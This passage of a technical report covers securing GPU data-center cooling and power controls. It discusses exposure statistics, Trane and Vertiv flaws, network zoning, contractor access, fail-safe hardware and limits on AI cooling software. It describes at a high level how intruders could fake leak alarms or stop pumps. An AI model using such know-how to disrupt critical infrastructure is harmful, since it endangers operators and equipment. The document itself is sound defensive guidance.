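
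One of the trends does concern power equipment. In Germany, the number of exposed computers running a program that manages APC-brand UPS units more than doubled during 2025 but remained modest. Some of these computers trust another machine's report about the UPS, so a false report could make them shut down. Umbelino links the increase to Frankfurt's many data centers, but the evidence is again mainly geographic. Flare and Bitsight sell security monitoring, so they benefit from concern about exposed devices.

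### Where the 90% figure comes from

Facilities Dive, a trade news site, reported that almost 90% of data-center BMSs use unprotected protocols, a figure that is now widely repeated. It comes from *State of CPS Security*, a July 2026 report by Claroty, which sells protection for industrial and building equipment. The exact figure is 88% of 66,395 BMS devices.

The report counts devices, and one large site can have thousands, so a few large sites could supply most of the sample. The accompanying press release, Claroty (2026), describes more than 750,000 devices across "the world's biggest data center facilities" but doesn't give the number of sites or explain how the company chose them. The sites may belong to Claroty's own customers, who could be more careful than average or could have bought protection because they had problems. Another table in the report counts only 39,335 BMS devices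 and doesn't explain the difference.

The 88% figure is still believable, given how common BACnet and Modbus are, but it describes what an intruder could do after reaching the BMS network, not how many outsiders can reach it.

Claroty's figures for direct exposure are much lower. Of 174,577 cooling, power and other infrastructure devices, 993 were directly on the internet, or about 0.6%, although the report's figure is 0.4%. Only one of 3,695 cooling and ventilation devices was directly exposed.

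The report puts more emphasis on devices "one hop" from the internet, meaning they communicate with another system that makes risky outgoing connections. This was true of 41% of power distribution units (which feed electricity to the servers in a rack), about 33% of cooling devices and 14% of BMS devices. An attacker would first have to take over the system in between, so these percentages show where to look for routes but don't measure how many would work.

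Claroty calculated the overall one-hop figure of 18% from the 174,577 infrastructure devices, but Facilities Dive applied it to all 750,000 devices. Claroty's press release makes this mistake easy to make by putting "nearly 1 in 5 assets" next to the larger number.

### Flaws in a cooling controller and UPS cards

In June 2026, Claroty publicized flaws in two products that data centers use. Claroty's *Turning Up the Heat* covers the Trane Tracer SC+, which controls heating, ventilation and cooling. *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* covers Vertiv cards that connect an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to a network.

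Official warnings and fixes were already available. CISA published *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* in May 2025 and *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* in March 2026.

| | Trane controller | Vertiv UPS cards |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of flaw | A predictable login check, a way to crash the controller, information available without a login, and passwords and keys built into the product | A way around the login, and a memory error that could let an attacker run software on the card |
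| Severity scores | 5.8 to 8.1 | 9.8 for both |
| What Claroty showed | How the login check works, and that it could decrypt the built-in passwords | That it could replace the password on a real card and log in |
| What it inferred | An attacker could disrupt a data center's cooling | An attacker could cut power to a whole data center |
| Fix | Tracer SC+ version 6.30.2313 for three flaws; Trane strengthened its own cloud security for the fourth and gave customers information about the fifth | RDU101 version 1.9.1.2_0000001 and IS-UNITY version 8.4.3.1_00160 |
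| Attacks known to CISA at publication | None | None |

The most serious Trane flaw gives an attacker full control of the device, but only if someone has turned on a remote support service that is off by default. An inventory should therefore record whether that service is on. Claroty describes no test on a working cooling plant, where the effect would depend on which machines the controller runs and whether their local controllers would block a dangerous command.

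Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment with High Potential* (2026), the press release for both studies, describes the equipment as "used primarily in data centers". That is doubtful for the Trane controller, which TrendAI calls a commercial heating and cooling platform. Many GPU data centers may not have one, or may use it only for offices and corridors.

The Vertiv test was more direct, but it didn't involve a UPS. Claroty's researchers couldn't afford one, so they bought a second-hand card and powered it on a workbench. They were able to set a new password on the card without a valid login. Claroty later writes that the team was "able to shut off connected devices", but its account doesn't describe a UPS or any other equipment for the card to shut off. A shutdown command from the card would probably turn off a UPS, but the test didn't demonstrate this.

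Large sites have many UPS units, so in most designs an attacker would have to reach more than one card, or a system that manages them together, to shut down a whole data center. The UPS units would also have to power the GPU racks, which they don't in NVIDIA's template.

Neither manufacturer answered Facilities Dive's request for comment, so Claroty's account of the possible consequences is largely unchallenged. A tenant can get more useful information by asking its landlord whether the building has either product, which software version it runs, what it controls and who can reach it from outside.

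## Restricting remote access

Once a site has listed the routes into its cooling and power controls, it can start closing them. Direct internet connections are a sensible place to start, because closing them costs little and shuts out anyone who finds equipment by scanning. The next steps are to separate the control network from other networks and divide the controls into zones. The site can then route outside maintenance connections through a monitored gateway and allow readings out but no commands in.

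*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, starts with a written business case for each connection. The case covers why the site needs the connection, what a break-in through it could do, and which senior person is accountable for the risk. If nobody can explain why a connection exists, the site can probably remove it.

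### Taking equipment off the internet

Midnight Blue's *Don't bother patching*, which the Dutch security company published after the refrigeration attacks of 2026, gives three ways to keep remote maintenance without exposing a controller to everyone:

- **A list of permitted addresses** is usually the quickest to set up, but an attacker who takes over a computer in the contractor's office can get through.
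- **A private mobile network** hides the equipment from internet scans. It isn't a safe zone, though, since the intruders in Poland reached the heat plant through such a network.
- **A virtual private network (VPN)** is an encrypted connection that users have to log in to. It gives more control over who enters, but the VPN device itself faces the internet and needs prompt updates.

Owners often have reasons for leaving equipment exposed. Midnight Blue notes that maintenance staff are scarce, and that ending remote maintenance can violate a service agreement or an insurance condition. An owner can limit remote access to a list of approved addresses the same day, then agree on a better arrangement with the contractor and insurer.

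Remote access restrictions usually fail because of a forgotten cellular modem, which stays online after the firewall has closed every other route. To prevent new ones, the site can require written approval for any connection a contractor installs, and check the control cabinets after each visit.

NCSC also recommends that control equipment start its own outbound connections, so that the firewall can block incoming ones. This hides the equipment from scanners, but data can flow both ways once a connection is open. A chiller that connects to its manufacturer's cloud service can still receive commands from it.

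### Separating the control network

Many operators rely on an air gap, meaning that the control network has no connection to any other network. *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that true physical gaps are rare outside high-security settings such as military sites. Staff often cross the gap with USB drives, software links and VPN web portals to produce reports or do maintenance. For example, the server that compiles the monthly power report may be cabled to both the control network and another network, and an intruder who takes over that server can then reach the chillers.

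A GPU site that uses NVIDIA's leak response can't have a true air gap, because the cluster software and the BMS need to exchange messages within seconds. It can still have a boundary with very few connections across it. To design one, engineers can use the international standard IEC 62443, grouping equipment with similar security needs into zones and then defining each permitted path between zones as a conduit.

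The conduit between the cluster software and the BMS might carry only leak reports, instructions about power and coolant, and the two systems' regular check-in signal, and a firewall would block everything else. Servers that both sides need, such as the reporting server, belong in a demilitarized zone (DMZ), a small buffer network with controls on the traffic in and out.

The simplest filters allow or block traffic by address and protocol, and NCSC treats this filtering as the minimum between zones. A firewall that inspects message contents can let a program read a pump's speed but not change it. The main ongoing task is keeping the rules current. Each new pump may need a rule, and a mistake can block a message the plant depends on.

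In August 2026, NIST released a quick-start sheet on building controls for owners with limited resources. It warned that the risk of attack increases significantly as these controls are connected to company networks and the cloud. NIST's earlier *Tips & Tactics Control System Cybersecurity*, which covers control systems in general, recommends a DMZ and suggests two-factor login for remote access. It also tells owners to disable people's accounts immediately when they leave.

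NIST's longer OT guide, SP 800-82, has separate lists of security measures for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A GPU hall's pumps would probably count as high-impact and the office heating as low-impact, which is a good reason to keep the two systems apart even if one contractor maintains both. According to NIST (2026), a multi-year project will identify the measures that different types of building need. Until then, data-center operators have to adapt the general lists themselves.

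### Splitting cooling and power into zones

A spare chiller doesn't help if the same account can turn off every chiller. NCSC recommends that no single person, role or system have complete control of a critical function. For redundant equipment, this means **a zone should contain no more units than the plant has spares**. The table applies this rule to a plant that needs four chillers to carry its full load.

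| Chillers installed | How the zones divide them | Chillers left if an attacker stops the largest zone | Share of full load they can cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All in one zone | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | Three and two | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | One in each zone | 4 | 100% |
| 8 | Four and four | 4 | 100% |

A plant with only one spare chiller needs a separate network zone for each chiller, not just one for each half of the plant. Separate zones aren't enough if all the chillers depend on one valve or pump station, so engineers need to check the pipes as well as the network.

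Supervisory control is harder to divide because its purpose is to coordinate many machines. Giving each zone its own supervisory server is safer than giving each zone its own account on a shared BMS server, because an intruder who takes over the shared server may be able to use every account. However, separate servers cost more to maintain, and the plant may use more energy because no single program can select the most efficient mix of chillers.

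Racks with two power feeds can follow the same rule, with a different account for each feed's breakers. NVIDIA's leak response complicates this, because the BMS has to cut every feed to a leaking rack. A reasonable compromise is to give each row its own leak controller, which can cut both feeds but only in that row. In the earlier example of 64 racks in eight rows, an intruder who took over one leak controller could turn off only the eight racks in its row.

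Zones often fail because people take shortcuts. A contractor may use the same password in every zone, or an engineer may add a temporary rule that allows all traffic and forget to remove it. A good test is to log in with each account and list every machine it can change.

### Letting contractors in through one gateway

A maintenance gateway is a server in the DMZ that relays a contractor's connection to the equipment. NCSC prefers one well-protected gateway for all contractors to a separate VPN for each. A visit could work like this:

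1. The contractor requests access to a particular machine and gives a reason.
2. Someone at the site approves it for a few hours.
3. The technician logs in under their own name, using a method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key.
4. The gateway connects the technician to that machine only and records the session.
5. Access ends at the set time, even if nobody remembers to close it.

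Automatic expiry matters because temporary permissions can become permanent, as KMC Controls' *Building Automation Security Starts with Four Simple Questions* warns. It also limits the harm if a contractor forgets to report that a technician has left. Shared passwords weaken these protections because the site can't tell who logged in or cancel one person's access. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025) therefore advises buyers to look for manufacturers that have eliminated shared passwords from their products.

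The main drawback of requiring approval for remote access is delay, especially at night. If approval takes ten minutes while all 64 racks are off, the site loses 768 GPU-hours at 72 GPUs per rack, or about $1,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. Faster approval is unlikely to keep any more racks running, because liquid-cooled racks would usually shut down before a remote technician could fix anything.

For emergencies, the site can keep an account that bypasses the normal checks. NCSC says any attempt to use it should set off the security team's highest-priority alarm. If staff use the account for routine work, the security team will soon start ignoring the alarm.

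A gateway can't check whether an approved technician's command is sensible, and the technician's laptop may carry malware. A second person should therefore approve any work that could affect more than one row. The gateway is also an attractive target because every contractor uses it, so it should be among the first systems to receive updates.

### Letting readings out without letting commands in

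Office staff and customers often need temperature and power readings but rarely need to control the equipment. The control network can copy these readings to a database in the DMZ, where other software can retrieve them without contacting a controller.

For stronger protection, the site can send the copy through a data diode, hardware that carries data in only one direction, which a software error can't reverse. But the receiver can't ask for missing data again, and staff can't use the link to repair the sending computer. O'Brien describes an international data-center landlord that is exploring the use of diodes to see spare power and cooling across its sites and move GPU work accordingly.

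A read-only software link is cheaper than a data diode but less secure, because the computer on the control network still has to receive and process each request, and a flaw in its software could let an attacker in. Some sites install a second diode in the opposite direction to get replies. NCSC advises against using such a pair for two-way communication if only software checks what comes in, because this brings back much of the risk that the first diode removed.

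AI cooling services are harder to fit into this arrangement. In a March 2026 pilot, Phaidra, CoreWeave, NVIDIA and Applied Digital reported 75–80% fewer temperature spikes in clusters of GB200 GPUs. According to O'Brien, the AI system could respond in under ten seconds, compared with three to five minutes for the CDU's own controls. That speed probably requires a continuous two-way link, which a diode would block.

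An operator who wants this benefit could run the AI system on a server inside the control network and send only performance data outside. Updates would come through the maintenance gateway. In the pilot, the CDU returned to its own controls if the AI system failed, so a site with the same design could disconnect the AI system during an attack and keep its normal cooling.

### What BACnet Secure Connect adds

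BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC) is the secure version of the BACnet protocol. Each device needs a digital certificate, a file that proves its identity, before it can join the network. Someone who plugs a laptop into a plant-room socket therefore can't simply start sending commands to the devices, as they could with ordinary BACnet. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading or altering messages in transit. The devices communicate through a central hub, with a second hub as a backup.

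BACnet/SC authenticates the devices that join the network, but harmful commands can still arrive with a valid certificate if an intruder takes over the BMS server or an authorized operator misuses it. Old devices need a router to translate for them, and messages beyond that router have no more protection than before. BACnet/SC also doesn't protect pumps that use Modbus.

Encryption also prevents a firewall from distinguishing commands that read a value from commands that change it, unless the site lets the firewall decrypt them. Being able to decrypt them makes the firewall a more valuable target.

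Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades, but few owners and operators use them, according to a February 2026 CISA study quoted by MeriTalk. CISA interviewed owners and operators to learn why. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* summarizes the reasons as cost, complexity and operational risk.

Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that operators feared an expired certificate could block a critical safety message. Responsibility for certificates is often unclear too, because operators manage the devices while security staff manage the certificate system. Some operators considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them later. That seems reasonable for a trial, provided one person is responsible for renewals and the system sends alerts well before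 a certificate expires.

CISA advises owners to prioritize remote-access paths and firmware uploads. A GPU site could therefore start with the links between zones, and it could require BACnet/SC in new equipment. Replacing every old controller at once would be expensive and could cause the outages the project is meant to prevent.

### Disconnecting or updating first

Midnight Blue advises owners not to spend scarce staff time on updates. After the refrigeration attacks, its researcher Carlo Meijer examined the latest software for a Danfoss controller, the AK-SM800A. In less than an hour, he found six previously unknown flaws that could let an attacker take it over without logging in. Installing every available update would not have removed any of them. Midnight Blue argues that Danfoss's guidance wrongly suggests updates are enough.

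Finding six flaws so quickly strongly suggests that this controller has more, so it shouldn't be on the public internet, whatever version it runs. The finding is much weaker evidence about a CDU or chiller from another manufacturer.

Government agencies disagree with Midnight Blue less than its title suggests. When CISA warned of attacks on Siemens controllers in August 2026, it told owners both to install critical updates and to stop exposing the controllers to the internet, according to Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026). The two sides differ mainly on which to do first when there isn't time for both.

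Updates can be urgent for equipment that has to stay reachable. In Kovacs (2026), in *Hackers Probe Newly Disclosed Flaws in Copeland Refrigeration Controllers*, attackers quickly targeted two of 14 newly disclosed flaws. Updating cooling equipment takes longer than updating an office computer because it needs a planned maintenance period, as BetaNews' *Priorities for data center OT security in the cloud era* points out. The best order therefore depends on where the equipment sits:

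| Equipment | First step | When to update |
|---|---|---|
| Controller exposed to the internet | Disconnect it or move it behind the gateway | Before reconnecting it, or immediately if it has to stay online |
| Firewall, VPN or maintenance gateway | Update it, since it has to face outside networks | As soon as a security update is available |
| BMS server and operator workstations | Separate them from the office network | On a regular schedule, ahead of the local controllers |
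| Pump or chiller controller inside a zone | Limit which machines can reach it | During planned maintenance, one redundant unit at a time |
| Controller that no longer gets updates | Isolate it | Set a date to replace it |

Updating a pump controller deep inside a zone may protect it less than owners expect, because an intruder can send it commands over ordinary BACnet or Modbus without exploiting a flaw. Updates still help with recovery, because some flaws let an attacker stay inside a device. Midnight Blue warns that the six flaws it reported could give an attacker lasting access, possibly even after a reset.

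### When the landlord controls the cooling

A tenant that owns its GPUs but rents the building can't carry out most of these steps itself. It has to get them into the contract, preferably before signing, when it can still choose another building. The table lists suggested terms and where a landlord would have good reason to refuse them.

| Subject | What the tenant should get | What the landlord may reasonably refuse |
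|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Named users, access that expires, and no outside account that can stop all the cooling for the tenant's racks | Giving the tenant its own login to the controls |
| Notice | Five working days' warning of planned remote work, an automatic alert when cooling fails, and prompt notice of a suspected break-in | Delaying an emergency repair until the tenant agrees |
| Data | Live water temperature, flow, pump status and alarms, plus a year of records showing who changed what | Data about other tenants |
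| Audit | A yearly list of accounts and remote routes that can affect the tenant's cooling, tests by an independent assessor, and root-cause reports after failures | Complete network diagrams, or scans of working controllers without supervision |
| Enforcement | Deadlines for fixing problems, lower fees if the landlord misses them, and a right to leave after repeated failures | Unlimited liability for lost computing time |

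The alert has to be automatic because a phone call would probably be too slow. In the 64-rack example, a chiller failure leaves about eight minutes to respond. If the tenant needs five minutes to save its work and reduce the load, the alert has to arrive within three.

Giving a tenant its own login to the cooling controls would add another account for an attacker to steal. A one-way feed of live readings would meet most of the need for a login. To keep the audit fairly simple, a tenant could adapt the questions about service providers and access control from a checklist described in IFMA's *17 Steps to Securing Your Operational Technology and Supporting IT Infrastructure*. The checklist is based on NIST standards and the IEC 62443 series.

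The landlord also needs protection from the tenant. It should limit the link between the tenant's cluster software and the building management system (BMS) to the tenant's own racks, and have the right to close the link during an attack.

The contract should also name one person on each side who can order a contractor's access cut off at any hour. KMC Controls cites consultant Fred Gordy's term "response paralysis" for what happens when nobody knows who is in charge during an incident. In a shared building, the landlord might wait for the tenant's approval while the tenant assumes the landlord has already acted.

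A company renting a few racks probably can't change a standard lease, but it can ask who has remote access to the cooling and when the landlord last tested the controls. It can treat a refusal to answer as a reason to look elsewhere.

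## Keeping equipment safe when a controller is compromised

An intruder with a contractor's working login can send a pump any command its controller accepts. Engineers can prepare for this by assuming that every access control has failed and working out which commands the equipment still can't carry out. For example, if a pump's hardware prevents it from running below a minimum speed, some coolant keeps moving whatever command the controller sends.

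A safeguard against a compromised controller works only if the intruder can't change it over the network. It can be a wire, a switch, a tank of water or a separate controller with fixed settings. A temperature limit stored in the building management system (BMS) guards against an operator's typing error, but someone who takes over the BMS can delete it.

### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
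|---|---|---|
| Local control without the BMS | Loss of the BMS or its network | Tampering with the local controller itself |
| Fixed limits on setpoints and their rate of change | Extreme or sudden commands | Slow changes within the limits, and false sensor readings |
| Wired interlocks | Commands that would put a machine in a forbidden state | Situations the designer didn't foresee, and someone setting off the interlock on purpose |
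| Manual override | A controller that keeps giving bad commands | Failures that take only seconds |
| Separate safety sensors | False readings from the controller's own sensors | False readings from both sets, if they share wiring or a network |
| Backup power for pumps | Power cuts and voltage dips | Stop commands and closed valves |
| Stored cold water | Loss of the chillers, for a limited time | Stopped pumps, or a closed valve between the tank and the racks |

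Local control keeps the plant running when the BMS is unavailable, but the controller may keep using a setpoint that the intruder sent earlier. It is safer for the controller to revert to its own preset setpoint once valid messages from the BMS stop. That setpoint should provide more cooling than the racks need. An intruder could still force the change by cutting the connection, but this would only waste some energy. Staff can also disconnect the BMS when they no longer trust it.

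Setpoint limits determine how much thermal margin an intruder can use up. In the earlier example, eight racks have 2,000 kg of coolant, supplied at 30 °C to hardware rated for 45 °C. If heat rejection stops, the coolant reaches 45 °C in about 112 seconds. If the local controller accepts setpoints up to 35 °C, an intruder can reduce that to 75 seconds, and if it accepts 45 °C, the intruder can remove the margin entirely.

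Limiting how fast the coolant temperature can change gives staff time to notice a problem. At half a degree a minute, raising the coolant from 30 °C to 35 °C takes ten minutes. The controller also needs a minimum coolant temperature, because water condenses on pipes colder than the room's dew point and could set off leak sensors. Pump speed and valve position need their own limits, since reduced flow also heats the chips.

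None of these limits help when a false reading makes warm coolant look cold. A wired interlock can respond to the actual condition. For example, a flow switch in the pipe opens or closes a circuit depending on how fast the coolant is moving, without any software.

Some water utilities already protect pumps this way. *PUMP X SOFT START 2* (2024), a standard drawing from Peel Region, a municipality in Ontario, requires motor protection and leak detection that don't rely on a programmable controller. Slides from the American Public Works Association recommend a pressure switch after each pump, wired to the pump's controller, as part of an "assume breach" design. But motor protection saves the motor by stopping the pump, and the GPU racks then lose that pump's flow.

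Valves can also need physical limits. *A Supercomputing Center Experience With Cooling Control Design* (Kercher and New) reports that an automatic change in one large valve at a Wyoming center moved some pipes by as much as six inches and caused a jolt that staff felt throughout the building. This was an accident during commissioning, and staff never established the exact cause. A slow-turning actuator limits the valve's speed whatever the command, but it also takes longer to close the valve during a leak.

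The center then let its operators decide when to switch between free cooling and the chiller, while software still moved the valves. That suited a site that has operators present around the clock and runs its chiller about 80 hours a year. An intruder with an operator's login could still make the switch.

A true manual override bypasses the controller. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) recommends hand-off-auto switches. In the "hand" position, a pump runs regardless of the controller's commands. Someone has to walk to the switch, which can be fast enough to save a site that is slowly losing its chillers but probably takes too long to save racks whose pumps have stopped.

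Operators can check the controller's readings against separate safety sensors. ASME describes engineers who added their own temperature, flow and pressure sensors while testing a CDU, to compare their readings with those from the CDU's own sensors. A site could install a second set permanently, with its own wiring and power.

### Backup pumps and stored water

Davis and Bizo (2023) report in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* that most data centers have a UPS for their computers but not for their cooling. They recommend backup power for the coolant pumps because generators can take up to a minute to start.

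This backup can be small compared with the load it protects. For three CDUs that cool 4 MW, Vertiv offers a UPS of 90 to 120 kVA, or 2–3% of the cooling load. The UPS has to handle the starting current of motors, which can be up to 1.5 times their normal current. Vertiv warns that a voltage dip of 10–15% can trip a pump's variable-speed drive, so a buyer should ask how the drives behave during a dip.

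Backup power for the pumps matters most where the GPUs also have backup power, but the pump UPS is another device to protect. If it has a network card that accepts commands, an intruder may be able to use it to stop the pumps. A wired status signal would give staff the alarms without giving an intruder a way to send commands.

Stored water can last much longer. The Wyoming center's tank holds 135,000 gallons, or about 511 tonnes, which with a margin of 10 K could absorb the heat of the 64 racks in the earlier example for about 43 minutes. A large valve controls the flow through the tank, so a wrong valve position could cut off the whole reserve. An interlock that opens the path to the tank whenever the supply gets too warm would help.

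Stored water also makes it easier to restart the chillers. Wild explains that in the Sydney failure, hot returning water caused too much pressure inside the chillers. McGlocklin recommends tanks on both the rack coolant loop and the facility water loop in *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers*. If someone closes the valve between the facility tank and the CDUs, that tank can't help, but the rack tank still can as long as the pumps run.

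Some cold plates use a different coolant that boils and keeps absorbing heat without a pump, providing a reserve that no command can turn off. Davis and Bizo estimate that this reserve lasts 30 to 60 seconds after the pumps stop. NVIDIA's current racks don't offer this option because their mixture of water and glycol doesn't boil at these temperatures.

### Why spare CDUs can mislead

Suppose four CDUs share one rack coolant loop, and any three of them can cool the racks. Each has an independent 1% chance of failing during some period. The chance that two or more fail is

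6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%.

The three terms cover exactly two, three and four failures. Suppose one supervisory account can stop all four CDUs, and an intruder has a 1% chance of taking it over in the same period. That alone creates a 1% chance of losing all the cooling, about 17 times the chance of losing too many CDUs to ordinary faults. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has good data on how often intruders take over such accounts.

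A fifth CDU would reduce the chance of a shortage from faults to about 0.001%, but the 1% chance from a compromised account would stay the same. Splitting control between two accounts, with two CDUs each, would raise the chance of a shortage to about 2%, because an intruder could use either account to stop two CDUs. The remaining two would provide some cooling, but not enough.

With a separate account for each CDU, an intruder would need two accounts, and the chance falls back to 0.06% if the accounts are independent. If a contractor keeps all four passwords on one laptop, the chance returns to 1%. A hardwired interlock that keeps three CDUs running while the racks are on would be more dependable, provided a real leak can still override it.

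Ordinary faults aren't always independent either. One voltage dip can trip the drives on all four CDUs. Penn State's *Keeping hot data cool* describes a project to study how a single failed motor or valve can cause a whole data center to overheat.

Commissioning tests can miss weaknesses that several machines share. The engineers in ASME's account simulated a fault in one pump and watched how the other responded. That is a good test for a problem in a single pump, such as a worn bearing, but operators also need to know what happens when both pumps receive the same stop command.

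### When an automatic power-off becomes a switch

An automatic power-off protects the hardware, but a faked signal can trigger it too. There are three main ways to respond to a signal that may be false:

| Response | If the signal is false | If water is leaking | If the coolant has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down on a single alarm | Healthy machines turn off | The power goes off soonest | The power goes off soonest |
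| Wait for two independent signals | The machines keep running, unless someone fakes both | Water may reach live parts during the wait | The chips may overheat during the wait |
| Reduce power in stages | The machines run slowly for a while | The electronics stay live, so this helps little | The chips take longer to overheat |

Requiring two sensors to agree before a shutdown reduces false shutdowns but increases missed leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor independently has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given period and a 1% chance of missing a real leak. Requiring two sensors to agree cuts false shutdowns to 0.01% but raises missed leaks to about 2%. With three sensors and a rule that any two must agree, both figures are about 0.03%. Lampe and Gold suggest this kind of voting for spotting abnormal readings. Voting offers little protection if all three sensors report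 through one controller, because an intruder there can fake all three readings.

The second signal should measure something different from the first. For example, a sensing rope detects water on the floor, while a pressure gauge detects a loss of coolant from the loop. Together, they would be convincing evidence of a large leak. But a slow drip might never lower the pressure enough for the gauge to detect, so a site that always waits for both signals could leave water dripping onto a live server.

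Davis and Bizo say that a leak inside a server leaves "effectively zero" time before the electronics are damaged, and that short-circuit damage usually means replacing the hardware completely. A single sensor should therefore be enough to turn off one rack. McGlocklin, who works for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, says one rack can cost $3 million or more. A false alarm that interrupts a job on 24 racks of 72 GPUs each, losing 15 minutes of work and an hour for the restart, would cost about $4,300 at $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, a site could accept nearly 700 false alarms to save one rack from total loss.

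That comparison is sound for faulty sensors but not for an attacker, who can repeat a false alarm as often as they like. A site can limit the harm by requiring more evidence to turn off more racks. One sensor could turn off a rack, two independent signals could turn off a row, and only a person could turn off a hall. This would change the defaults in NVIDIA's Mission Control, which turns off larger areas automatically as more devices report leaks.

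The site can also make leaks less urgent by using a negative-pressure loop, which keeps the coolant below the pressure of the surrounding air. A crack then draws air in instead of letting coolant out. Davis and Bizo say this eliminates the short-circuit risk and gives operators time to intervene. This makes waiting for a second leak signal much safer, though air in the loop can eventually reduce cooling.

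**If coolant stops flowing, the racks should instead reduce power before turning off**, because GPUs heat more slowly at lower power. By the earlier rough estimate, a GPU with no coolant flow reaches its limit in about ten seconds. If its power drops to half after two seconds, it has about 16 seconds left instead of eight. That may be enough time for a standby pump to start or for a second sensor to confirm the problem. If the flow doesn't return, the racks turn off. If the alarm was false, they return to full power, and the job has only been slowed.

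The early reduction in power has to be automatic and shouldn't depend on cluster software that an intruder may control. NVIDIA's power brake, which cuts a GPU's clock speed when it receives an external signal, could do this if the server maker provides a connection for it. An intruder who faked the flow signal could still slow the cluster, but that is much less harmful than being able to turn it off.

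### When AI adjusts the cooling

AI cooling software sends commands all day, so a site needs to limit what the software can do in case it makes a mistake or someone takes it over. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early design from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The software read thousands of sensors every five minutes and sent new settings from the cloud to several Google data centers. It saved about 30% of cooling energy on average.

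DeepMind listed eight safeguards. The AI discarded actions it wasn't confident about, and the system checked the rest against safety limits, first in the cloud and then at the data center. The system also monitored those limits continuously and kept in constant contact with the site. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Ordinary on-site control rules were ready to take over, and operators could override the AI at any time.

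An attacker who controlled the AI service's cloud software could skip two of these safeguards, the software's confidence estimate and its own safety check. The check at the data center, the on-site rules and the operators' override would still work unless the attacker could also reach the local control system, so those three are the most worth copying.

Jim Gao, who co-wrote that account, now runs Phaidra, whose AI agents adjust CDUs at GPU sites. According to Phaidra (2026), the agents use the racks' power draw to predict heat before the coolant warms up. CoreWeave is extending them across its liquid-cooled machines. The agents respond in under ten seconds, so people have little chance to catch a bad command before it takes effect. The fixed limits in the CDU therefore matter more than they did at Google in 2018.

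Phaidra's *Virtual Plant Operator Technology* (2024) describes safeguards much like DeepMind's, including permitted setpoint ranges, checks for old data and drifting sensors, and a manual kill switch. The plant returns to local control if the connection fails. Phaidra says a detected cyberattack also triggers this, but an intruder who sends plausible setpoints may go undetected. The article covers industrial plants in general, so a buyer should ask which of these safeguards protect its CDUs and whether they run at the site or in Phaidra's cloud.

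The AI may use up the thermal margin the site needs when the AI is turned off. Phaidra says its steadier temperatures let operators safely supply warmer water, which saves chiller energy. If the site with 2,000 kg of coolant relies on the AI to prevent temperature spikes and raises its supply from 30 °C to 40 °C, its reserve after a loss of heat rejection falls from 112 seconds to about 37. If staff then disconnect the AI during an attack, the spikes return while the coolant is still warm. The fallback should therefore lower the GPUs' power until the coolant has cooled.

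Operators may also loosen the limits over time. DeepMind planned to widen its limits as the technology matured, and Phaidra says operators can do the same as they become more comfortable with its software. Wider limits may save energy, but they also let an intruder do more damage. A site should review each change as carefully as it would the removal of an interlock.

AI may soon control more of the equipment directly. *LC-Opt*, a simulated data center for testing AI controllers, lets them set cooling-tower temperatures, CDU temperature and flow, and the valves for groups of servers. Phaidra is helping to define standards that would let building, power and workload software communicate freely. A site that adopts these standards will need to decide which systems can send commands and which can only send readings. Engineers could use simulators like *LC-Opt* to send harmful commands to a simulated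 plant and check whether its limits hold.

### Cyber-informed engineering for a pump group

Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) is a design method from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center. Engineers first identify the worst physical harm that an attacker could cause through the controls, then change the equipment to prevent or reduce it. The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents 12 principles as questions for engineers to answer themselves at each stage of a project.

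The laboratory's most useful example for a data center is a hypothetical water-pumping station with cloud-based control, described in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024). The software supplier and cloud company both have good security, but the engineers assume an attacker still gets in and switches the pumps on and off until they break, causing an 18-month outage. They want protection that is physical, visible and not networked, so they choose a timer relay, a simple device that can enforce a delay between switching operations.

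Lampe and Gold describe three general kinds of engineered control. The first replaces software with physical equipment, the second lets physical equipment take over from software or combine with it, and the third adds a physical limit to back up the software limit. All three can help protect the group of four CDUs in the redundancy example. Suppose the group cools 24 racks of 130 kW each, and each CDU can cool eight racks.

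| What an intruder might do | Physical protection | What the intruder can still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all four CDUs | A wired flow switch starts one pump at full speed, bypassing its drive, and signals the GPUs to cut their power | The racks run at about a third of full power |
| Switch pumps on and off repeatedly | A timer relay keeps each pump running for a minimum time after it starts | Occasional stops |
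| Slow every pump | Physical switches on each drive set a minimum speed | Somewhat warmer chips |
| Raise the coolant temperature | A separate thermostat forces full cooling above a fixed temperature | A smaller thermal margin |
| Fake a leak | Leak sensors wired to each CDU can stop only that CDU, and network leak messages can't stop any | One CDU stops if someone tampers with its sensor on site |

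The pumping station's solutions need some changes for GPUs. A timer that keeps a pump off for several minutes would protect the motor but let the chips overheat, so the timer has to keep the pump running instead. The pump must still stop if motor protection trips or there is a real leak.

The station's engineers also avoided a networked variable-speed drive by choosing a pump that a relay turns on or off. A CDU usually needs variable speed to match changing loads and save energy. Lampe and Gold suggest considering drives whose settings staff change with physical switches, which would allow variable speed with a fixed minimum.

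The station can return to manual operation for up to two weeks under a staffing contract. In a GPU data center, nobody can adjust coolant flow by hand as quickly as GPU loads change, but staff can set the pumps to a fixed high speed. This wastes energy, which is acceptable during an attack.

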